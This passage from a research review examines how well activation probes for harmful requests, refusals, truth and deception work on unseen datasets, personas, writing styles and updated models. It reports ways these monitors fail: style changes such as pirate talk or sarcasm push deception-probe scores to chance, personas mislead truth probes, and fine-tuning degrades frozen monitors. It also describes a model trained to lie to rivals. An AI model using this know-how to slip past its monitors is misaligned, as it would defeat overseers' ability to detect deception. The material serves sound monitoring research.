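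Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 are shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts are active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones. The other six are active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so they would look like genuine signs of an attack to anyone who hadn't tried leaving datasets out.

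A low retention score means that a feature's weight depends on a single dataset, but the feature may still be worth learning. Six of the 14 features depend on Mosscap, the only dataset devoted to extracting passwords. A feature that detects requests for a password would lose its weight without Mosscap, even though it is a good sign of that kind of attack.

Fomin then removed the 14 features. If they caused the drop, the probe should have done better on unseen datasets, but its average AUROC on the mixed-class datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features took over their role. That is plausible, since a prompt's formatting probably affects hundreds of features. But the AUROC would also have stayed about the same if shortcuts had little to do with the drop. The test also covered only mixed-class datasets,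 so it left out HarmBench, where the probe had its worst failure on direct requests.

### The projection test

In the last test, which used raw activations, Fomin found the 16 directions that best distinguish the datasets, removed them from every activation vector, and trained new probes on what was left. LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Removing the dataset information should have raised accuracy if it were separate from information about malice.

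The effects on individual datasets were much larger, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The original probe's weight vector had a 9.2% overlap with the 16 directions, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Fomin concludes that the directions for dataset and malice partly overlap, so removing one damages the other.

However, some overlap is almost inevitable with these datasets. AdvBench is all malicious and Dolly is all benign, so a direction that separates AdvBench from Dolly also separates malicious from benign prompts. This result could occur even if the model represents malice and formatting quite separately. A cleaner test would remove only the directions that distinguish malicious datasets from one another and benign datasets from one another.

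### Seven remedies that didn't work

Fomin also tried standard methods for making classifiers work on new groups. Fomin tested the last method on Gemma-3-27B and the others on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Remedy | How it works | Change under LODO, points |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Penalises the network for features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Projection | Removes the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
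| Inverse-size weights | Gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Inverse-square-root weights | Does the same, but less strongly | −0.5 |
| Category weights | Balances the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Deleting shortcuts | Sets the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these methods comes close to recovering the loss. The tuning wasn't exhaustive, and adversarial training in particular gave unstable results, so a better version might exist. But large gains seem unlikely here. Most of the datasets have a single label, and reweighting them doesn't change that. Adversarial training has a more fundamental problem because the source dataset usually predicts the label in this collection, so a feature that carries no information about the source can't carry much about the label. Later methods that change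 the prompt or the probe have worked better. In David and Fomin's tests, adding a short instruction raised the HarmBench AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91.

A probe with these weaknesses can still detect some attacks better than the alternatives. Fomin compared it with Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe conversations, when both flagged 3% of benign prompts. The probe caught 60% of instructions hidden in documents, compared with 27% for Llama Guard. For direct harmful requests, the probe caught 64% and Llama Guard 97%.

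### Training on one dataset of attacks

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reported even worse transfer. They trained each probe on one malicious dataset and one benign dataset, Alpaca, which contains ordinary instructions. On a random 20% of the same data, accuracy was at least 98.8% for all seven models. The next table shows results on unseen datasets for three of these models. The Dolly column gives the share of harmless prompts that the probe classified as harmless, and the last two columns give the share of attacks it caught.

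| Model | Malicious training data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 94.8% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

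Larger models didn't help, and neither did using the first or middle layer instead of the last. The form of the prompts may explain much of this. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca contains mostly instructions, so a probe can separate the two by detecting questions. But AdvBench's harmful prompts are commands, so such a probe would label nearly all of them harmless.

Fomin's probes caught more of the examples in both datasets, probably because they were trained on many kinds of attack, including whichever of the two datasets was not being tested. Wang and colleagues also report only accuracy at a fixed threshold, so some of the misses may be due to shifted scores.

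When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models were right on at least 96.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench. They conclude that models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. The result shows that the models can make the distinction, but not that the answer was already present in the activations the probes used. Asking the question makes the models do further computation, and the answer may only appear then.

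### Comparing probes with word counts

If a classifier that only counts words does as well as a probe, there is little reason to think the probe detects anything deeper. Wang and colleagues tested naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate how often each word or short sequence of words (an n-gram) occurs in malicious and benign prompts. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on random splits, and usually above 95%. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) similarly reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for word counts on toxicity and jailbreak detection.

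This is good evidence that the datasets are too easy, but weaker evidence about what the probes use, because two classifiers can both get 98% for different reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify these cleaned prompts as harmless, but the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them as malicious.

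GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing their phrasing but keeping their harmless meaning. On AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes now classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Since neither version is harmful, the phrasing must account for the difference. The replacement words in the cleaned prompts were meant to look or sound like the originals, which produced odd phrases such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". The probes may have flagged some cleaned prompts because they were strange, but that can't easily explain why they flagged so many.

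Each probe was trained on one harmful dataset and one harmless dataset that were phrased differently, so phrasing alone was enough to separate them. The experiment shows that probes rely on phrasing when it separates the training data, but not what they would learn if the harmful and harmless prompts were phrased alike.

### Training on prompts that share their vocabulary

XSTest is a dataset of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, it includes questions about killing a Python process and about killing a person. Wang and colleagues' probes, trained on other data, flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts as harmful.

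Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest using four models without chat training. He sorted the prompts into eight groups, each with harmless and harmful prompts that share a type of wording, and held out one group at a time. The probes' average AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931, depending on the model. The best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, got 0.728. So the activations contain information about harm that is hard to get from the words alone, and a probe can find it if the training data prevent it from relying on the type of wording.

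The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on a new dataset. Tsatsos trained the probes on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The probes' AUROCs were 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test with only ordinary instructions as negatives would have made them look far more precise. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

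The comparison with text may also make the probes look better than they are, because 450 prompts are very few for a classifier that must learn each word's meaning from scratch. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the AUROC of a word-count classifier on toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000.

Other tests on unseen data favour probes too. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic data to detect high-stakes conversations. A word-count classifier trained on the same data did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) used one safety dataset, WildGuardMix, to train probes that combine many tokens and layers, and tested them on another, ToxicChat, where they beat several separate guard models. These results suggest that the extreme failures in *False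 Sense of Security* are due in large part to its narrow training data. They also show that a text-only baseline is informative only if it is tested on the same unseen datasets as the probe.

### Harmful requests and refusals

All of these probes predict a property of the request, whereas the labels for a refusal probe have to come from a particular model's responses. The two targets differ when a jailbreak makes the model comply with a harmful request, or when the model refuses a harmless one.

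*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* used those cases to find where each property appears. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted had activations similar to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the formatting that introduces the model's reply, their activations were closer to those of accepted harmless requests. So activations mostly reflect harmfulness at the earlier token and refusal at the later one.

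In the steering experiments that separated the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers checked the model's judgement by adding a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. For harmless prompts, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally didn't.

This may explain why moving Fomin's probe to just before the reply improved detection of HarmBench, AdvBench and the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, but greatly reduced it on LLMail. Models often refuse openly harmful requests, so a signal of refusal would help detect them. An email with hidden instructions may not trigger a refusal at all. Fomin's probe was trained on harmfulness labels at both positions, but at the later position it may have relied partly on refusal. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

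Labels can also mix harmfulness with refusal. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) trained a harmfulness probe on questions with and without responses, and labelled a harmful question followed by a refusal as not harmful. This labelling makes sense for judging a whole exchange, but it teaches the probe partly to detect refusals. The probe's 91% test accuracy came from a split of pooled datasets.

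### How little is known about refusal probes

No study of refusal probes seems comparable to Fomin's. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) labelled refusals carefully, generating 25 responses to each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. But it split the prompts at random, and its prompt-level training sets included only prompts on which the model behaved consistently. Its results therefore provide little evidence about how probes perform on new datasets or on requests that a model refuses only sometimes.

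*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closest to a group-level holdout. It trained a probe on plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested it on plain harmful requests and on jailbreaks that had succeeded in getting the model to answer. The probe failed to separate the jailbreaks from the plain harmful requests. This was wrong for a refusal probe but right for a harmfulness probe, since both kinds of request are harmful. The harmful requests in its training data were also ones a model would normally refuse, so the probe could have learned either property. A second probe, restricted to features that the researchers had already linked to refusal, did separate the two kinds of request.

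Models also refuse questions because they don't know the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would decline such a question or make up an answer. The probes beat the best text-only baseline by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. The training and test questions were random splits of one set. The only probes Kazei applied to other question sets without retraining were those that predicted whether the answer would be correct. It's unknown whether this kind of refusal shares a direction with refusing harmful requests.

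Kazei's experiments suggest that such a probe may detect the opening words typical of refusals rather than refusal itself. On Qwen3-1.7B, pushing activations along the probe's direction made nearly every wrong answer start with typical refusal words, such as "As of", but only about a third of those responses were refusals. If so, the probe could fail on a dataset where the model usually phrases its refusals differently.

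Refusal probes may transfer better than harmfulness probes, because *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that refusal directions are more consistent across categories of risk than harmfulness directions. To test this, researchers could run one model on all of Fomin's datasets, label each prompt by whether the model refused it, and repeat LODO once with the harmfulness labels and once with the refusal labels. Borderline datasets would contain both refusals and answers, so recognising the dataset would help a probe less in predicting refusal. The results would apply only to that model, since another model, or a later version, would refuse different requests.

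## Experiments that change the wording, role or style of the prompt

A held-out dataset usually differs from the training data in subject, format, length and labelling rules at once, so if a probe does badly on it, any of these differences could be the cause. A controlled experiment changes one of them and keeps the rest fixed. Wang and colleagues, for example, removed the harmful content of prompts but kept the grammar. In similar experiments on truth and deception probes, other researchers have changed the instruction, persona, style or spelling.

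### Two readings of the same labels

Suppose each prompt gives the model a statement and asks whether it is true. Some prompts instruct the model to answer truthfully and others to answer falsely. The table shows the answer the model should give under each instruction.

| | Told to answer truthfully | Told to answer falsely |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | "True" | "False" |
| The statement is false | "False" | "True" |

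A researcher trains a probe on activations from just before the model answers, using only prompts from the left column and labels for whether each statement is true. The probe gets a perfect score on new prompts from that column. It may have learned to detect either that the statement is true or that the model is supposed to answer "True". These two labels are identical throughout the left column, so neither collecting more prompts there nor holding out a topic will show which one the probe learned.

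Let t be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Let r be +1 if the requested answer is "True" and −1 if it is "False". Suppose the probe's score is

s = αt + βr

In the left column r = t, so s = (α + β)t. In the right column r = −t, so s = (α − β)t. A pure truth probe (α = 1, β = 0) and a pure requested-answer probe (α = 0, β = 1) therefore both give each left-column prompt a score of t. In the right column, the truth probe has an AUROC of 1 and the requested-answer probe 0. A mixture with α = 0.4 and β = 0.6 also has an AUROC of 1 in the left column and 0 in the right. The training data constrain only α + β, while performance in the right column depends on α − β.

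Other pairs of cells are ambiguous too. If the training data combine true statements with the truthful instruction and false statements with the other instruction, a probe can succeed just by detecting the instruction.

Even a probe trained on three of the four cells can fit its training data using only r and the instruction. Suppose no training prompt combines a true statement with the instruction to answer falsely. Let i be +1 for the truthful instruction and −1 for the other. Then r + i equals 2 for true statements with the truthful instruction and 0 in the other two training cells, so a threshold of 1 classifies all three correctly. In the missing cell the sum is −2, so the probe would label those true statements false. When the training data include all four cells, no weighted sum of r and i separates true statements from false ones, so a linear probe has to find something else that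 tracks truth.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls complete agreement between two possible labels "perfect aliasing" and tests its effects in a game with the same structure.

### A game with allies and rivals

In each round of the game, the system prompt contains a secret value, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the false one. It answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to values changes every round, so a probe can't succeed by predicting the letter.

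Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe for the secret value, trained only on rounds with allies, had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rounds with rivals at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of round scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the value was still decodable. The first probe had evidently learned something closer to the answer the model was supposed to give, though someone who saw only its score could easily conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

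The second probe was also trained on about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers of examples. This probably matters little, because extra rounds with allies would have had the same ambiguous labels.

Ambiguous training data (aliasing) can't rule out a failure, but they don't always lead to one. On the same model, the ally-only probe also reached 1.000 at earlier layers. It reversed only in later ones, where the coming answer probably influences the activations more. After another training run, Mistral-7B gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, and the ally-only probe scored 0.969 at the final layer.

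The most important limitation is that the prompt states the secret value, so the probe may only be detecting a retained copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, such as the number of items in two queues. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both roles stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against copying. When Jayabahu trained the probe on two of the four puzzle templates, it scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onward. But no model lied reliably in this version, so the extreme failure and recovery have appeared only in the easier game.

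Apollo Research's first recipe, based on contrasting instructions, has a related problem, because a model doesn't always obey its instructions. Jayabahu trained probes of this kind with one wording of the instructions held out at a time. He then gave the model a deceptive instruction in the held-out wording and tested whether the probe could distinguish rounds in which the model lied to a rival from rounds in which it disobeyed and told the truth. Only two of the five wordings produced at least 25 rounds of each kind, and the AUROCs for those two were 0.607 and 0.080. Two results are too few to generalise from, but neither probe would be usable as a lie detector. In another check, Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no value, and the probes still separated the two kinds of instruction even though there was no lie to detect.

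Scores can also differ between prompts because the researcher retrained the probe for each one. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B. When each of 14 versions had its own probe, trained only on allies, the AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With a single frozen probe, trained on the remaining version, it ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000, so the variation came largely from retraining. On one version, both probes were 100% accurate with allies, but the AUROC on rivals was 0.080 for the retrained probe and 0.986 for the frozen one.

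Retraining the probe sometimes works better than freezing it. When Jayabahu took probes trained on both roles in the easy game and applied them unchanged to the harder game, they scored as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

### Personas who assert false things

Role-play naturally creates cases where the requested answer differs from the truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) studied this by creating 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Three models each answered about 100 questions per persona, once in character and once as the default assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses.

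Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the one the default assistant consistently gives. By this standard, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it calls the Earth flat. Despite doubts about whether role-play is lying, they chose this standard for safety reasons, because users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for writing it. A probe's score depends partly on whose point of view is used to label the answers, as it does with the expectation-inverted lies that Ying and colleagues used.

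The first test compared the personas' false answers with the assistant's true ones. A probe could get a perfect score on this test by detecting the persona prompt, because the test covered only two of the four combinations of prompt and answer. The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which they placed both true and false answers after the persona prompt.

This removes one clue and introduces two others, because the true answer is now both unlikely and contrary to the instructions. Three more tests try to separate the possible causes by setting truth against one of them at a time:

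- **Likelihood.** The prompt includes examples of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief about arithmetic, say, and may or may not express it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

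The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for eight earlier probes, a version of one of them adapted to chat, and a new probe.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
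| Contrasting instructions (Apollo Research) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Contrasting instructions (an earlier version) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play (Apollo Research) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
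| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Apollo's first probe and the probe from Cooney and colleagues looked good with separate prompts for the two answers, but did worse than chance when both answers had the same prompt. A dataset holdout with separate prompts would not have revealed this.

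On the compliance test, all the earlier probes but one scored below 0.4, and the exception ranked the persona-belief examples entirely backwards. These probes' scores clearly depend more on something other than truth, and compliance is the most likely candidate. But every true answer in this test breaks the formatting rule and every false one follows it, so the test covers only two of the four combinations of truth and compliance. Adding true answers that follow the rule and false ones that break it would show how much each factor contributes.

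The three tests also don't explain very well which probes fail on personas. Cooney and colleagues' probe did at least as well on all three as the chat-format statement probe, but with the shared persona prompt it scored 0.328, while the statement probe scored 0.885. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' probe was almost perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.171 with the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that there are probably other, unidentified confounding factors.

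They present the comparison as mainly one of training data. But the fitting method and the layer must matter a great deal too, because the two probes with nearly identical contrasting instructions scored 0.438 and 0.824 with the shared prompt.

The new probe was trained on simple statements, both affirmative and negated, and on questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, followed by either the right or the wrong answer. Together, these cover all four combinations of true or false and compliant or non-compliant, so the probe's perfect compliance score is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on personas is better evidence that it generalizes, because the training data included no personas and its persona scores were at least 0.900 on all three models.

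### A scholar from 1500

A persona can also change what a truth probe detects. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to play a European scholar from 1500. The models labelled as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed at that time, compared with a baseline of 3% to 6%, and the truth probes' scores also moved towards "true". A monitor built on such a probe would tend to accept as true the falsehoods that the role produces.

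Ghosh tested whether the persona changes the model's answers by changing its internal representation of whether each statement is true. Removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the answer position accounted for just 1% to 18% of the effect, even though its scores had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers.

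This is good evidence that a direction can closely predict a model's answers while having little effect on them. It's weaker evidence that the answers don't depend on any representation of truth, because Ying and colleagues found several perpendicular directions that each carried information about truth, so others may have remained after the removal. Ghosh is also less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, and tested only linear probes.

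If some other factor links a probe's score to the answer, a new kind of prompt could break that link and make the probe unreliable as a detector. A high correlation on known prompts does not show whether this will happen.

A persona might also make a model more willing to call any statement true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by matching falsehoods that people of the persona's era believed with falsehoods on the same topic that they didn't believe. For a scholar in 1500, "the Sun circles the Earth" would belong to the first group and "the Earth circles the Moon" to the second. Both kinds are false, so if a probe's score rises only for the first, the persona's beliefs must be the reason. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the statements came from the user's side of the conversation, so it's unclear whether the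 model would have made them itself.

Whether a probe follows the persona seems to depend partly on its training data. With the shared persona prompt, the probe trained on plain statements scored 0.607 and the new probe 0.976 on the same model and answers. But the persona may also change the representation. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted directions for traits such as assertiveness under different personas, and found that they depend materially on the active persona. A direction extracted from the default assistant may therefore work less well when the model adopts another persona.

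### Pirates, poets and sarcasm

Style is easier to vary than a persona's beliefs, because it can change without affecting what is true or what the prompt asks for. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models using honest and deceptive instructions. The probes' AUROC on ordinary text was at least 0.998. Kumar then changed the style in eight ways, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang, poetry and sarcasm. The average AUROC dropped to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, slightly worse than chance, on the 27-billion-parameter model.

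Next, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The averages rose to 0.979 and 0.983. The models hadn't changed, so the probes' narrow training data must have been the main problem. The bigger drop on the larger model can't mean that this model represents deception less clearly, because the probe trained on more styles did at least as well on it as on the smaller model.

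Passing on all four held-out styles would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 53% on new styles, by the counting argument used earlier. All eight styles are also rather theatrical, and real users are more likely to write in a hurry or in a second language. A variety of styles also may not help with new kinds of deception. In the same study, probes transferred poorly between datasets of instructed lies, role-play and dishonest answers under pressure, and using the layer that worked best on the test dataset didn't help.

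It's also unclear that these probes detect lying. When told to deceive, the models still gave a correct answer in 29% to 41% of cases, and the dataset labels those answers as deceptive. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the label "told to deceive" matches "lied", when half the instructions are deceptive:

agreement = ½[(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

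If the models never lied when told to be honest, and lied 59% to 71% of the time when told to deceive, a perfect lie detector would be 80% to 86% accurate on Kumar's labels. The probes were about 98% accurate, so they must have been largely detecting the instruction. Training on more styles made this detection robust. That is useful, but a model that lies on its own initiative has no such instruction in its prompt.

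Kumar also rejects the idea that deception corresponds to a single direction, because the direction along which the data vary most gives an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a linear probe's score also depends on a single direction, w, and the probe reached 0.998. The result only shows that the direction with the most variation is the wrong one. The poor transfer between datasets is better evidence for Kumar's view.

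### Typos, word order and translation

Changing the wording can also make the information itself harder to find. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by altering true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") and translation into French and Spanish. Unlike Kumar, they trained a new probe on each altered version and tested it on the same version. Their results therefore indicate how well a probe can do when trained on the new wording, but don't measure transfer.

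On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for Azaria and Mitchell's statements started at 0.96 or higher. It fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less like what the model had learned to predict. Asking the model directly whether each statement was true also worked less well on the altered text, so the problem isn't confined to probes. The AUROC fell about as steeply for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

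Negation barely affected the small neural networks that Haller and colleagues used as one of their probes. The model still held the information about truth, so when an older probe fails on negated statements, the problem is in the probe. But translation lowered the AUROC considerably, even though the model could predict the translated text about as well as the original, so part of the loss on a new language might remain after retraining.

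Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge itself is shallow, but some of the loss could have simpler causes. A typo in a city's name can remove the word that decides whether the statement is true, and machine translation introduces mistakes. The researchers also concede that punctuation noise is unlikely in normal use. Still, adding altered text to the training data won't always restore a probe's performance as fully as it did in Kumar's experiment.

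### Topics that share a template

Some holdouts are too easy to be informative. In one experiment, *Rift* trained a probe on lies about one topic (geography, science or history), with 12 facts per topic, and tested it on each of the other two. The AUROC was a perfect 1.000 for all six pairs.

But every lie in the experiment came from the same role-play template, which invited the model to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Even a word-count classifier could get a perfect score by checking for the word "fiction". Holding out a topic can't expose this shortcut. The author, Petr Nyoma, states this limitation and suggests testing on a different kind of prompt.

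A later experiment in the same paper did so, replacing the role-play with a bluffing game. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model family. The drop from 1.000 isn't due to the template alone, because these probes also used a different input, the similarity of each activation to those of 48 reference prompts. Transfer between model families is a fairer comparison because the input was the same throughout. The average AUROC there was 0.933 when the template stayed the same and 0.821 when it changed.

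A probe can pass or fail depending on which group the tester holds out. Before choosing a group, it helps to ask what distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones besides the property itself. In *Rift* the template distinguishes them, so a new topic tests very little compared with a new template. For a probe trained only on rounds with allies, new wording from allies would be just as uninformative, so the test has to include rivals.

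Such a test can only break a correlation somebody has thought of. A new dataset breaks many at once, including ones nobody suspected, so its results are harder to explain but also harder to anticipate. Cooney and colleagues' probe on Gemma 4 illustrates why both are necessary. Three carefully designed tests found almost nothing wrong with it, but a new set of prompts revealed problems.

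## Old probes on updated models

The held-out group can also be a model version. Developers often update models to make them cheaper to run or better at some task, but a probe's weights are fitted only to the activations it was trained on.

### Frozen, refitted and repeated probes

The claim that a probe works on a new model can rest on quite different tests:

- Running a frozen probe on the updated model shows whether the existing monitor still works.
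- Refitting the probe shows whether the property is still decodable in the updated model.
- Repeating the whole method on an unrelated model shows that the recipe isn't peculiar to one model. Fomin's LODO tests on four models are an example. They don't show whether any of the resulting probes would survive an update.

Frozen probes are usually useless on unrelated models. The activation vectors may differ in length, and even when they don't, the hundredth entry in one model doesn't correspond to the hundredth in another. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, but in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that probes for trivia questions did no better than chance when moved from one to the other.

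After an update, the frozen and refitted scores are most informative together:

A_old − A_frozen = (A_old − A_refitted) + (A_refitted − A_frozen)

Suppose a probe's AUROC falls from 0.95 on the old model to 0.85 on the new one, and a probe refitted on the new model reaches 0.94. Then 0.01 of the drop comes from the property becoming harder to decode, and the other 0.09 comes from the old probe's weights no longer fitting the activations.

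### Duan's benchmark

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The four monitors were for harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and "refusal-compliance". Each probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt. Duan then froze the probes and tested them after twelve kinds of model update.

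Five of the updates are forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes less computing power to run. Six use LoRA, which reduces the computing power needed for fine-tuning by training small matrices and adding them to the original weights. Duan fine-tuned with LoRA on general instructions, on safety and refusals, and on removing personal information. Each result was tested twice, once with the matrices kept separate and once with them merged into the weights. The twelfth update is QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model already quantized to four bits, and for this one Duan used only the safety data.

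With six layers and five probes per layer, each trained on a different subsample, the design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 tests. Three of the quantized versions weren't available for Gemma, which leaves 2,520.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | Drops of at least 0.05 | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
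| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning did far more damage than quantization on both models. The exact percentages are much less certain than 2,520 tests would suggest, because the 1,680 fine-tuning tests come from only eight distinct fine-tunes. Duan tested 14 fine-tuned models, but six are merged copies of six others and fail in almost exactly the same places. Duan also calculated the confidence intervals, such as 40% to 47% for LoRA, as if every layer and subsample were separate evidence.

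Quantization may also explain little of QLoRA's higher rate. The QLoRA models were trained only on safety data, which was the main kind of training that degraded Duan's harmfulness probes, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals with both methods. Ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUROC with QLoRA and 5.1 to 9.7 with LoRA, so neither method was clearly worse.

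### Privacy probes and "refusal" probes

The damage also varied greatly between monitors. A third of the tests summarized in the next table involve quantization, so the rates for fine-tuning alone would be higher.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Drops of at least 0.05 | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
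| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| "Refusal-compliance" | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

Small changes in AUROC can hide larger losses of recall at the thresholds monitors use. The harmfulness probes lost a median of 2.4 points of AUROC but 10 points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

The "refusal-compliance" probe uses labels from XSTest, which record whether each prompt is safe or unsafe, not whether Gemma or Qwen refused it. It is therefore a second harmfulness probe, trained on safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming vocabulary. Duan concludes that retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily spoil the monitor for it, but the benchmark can't test this for refusals because it has no monitor of actual refusals.

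Part of its apparent stability comes from its high starting score. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

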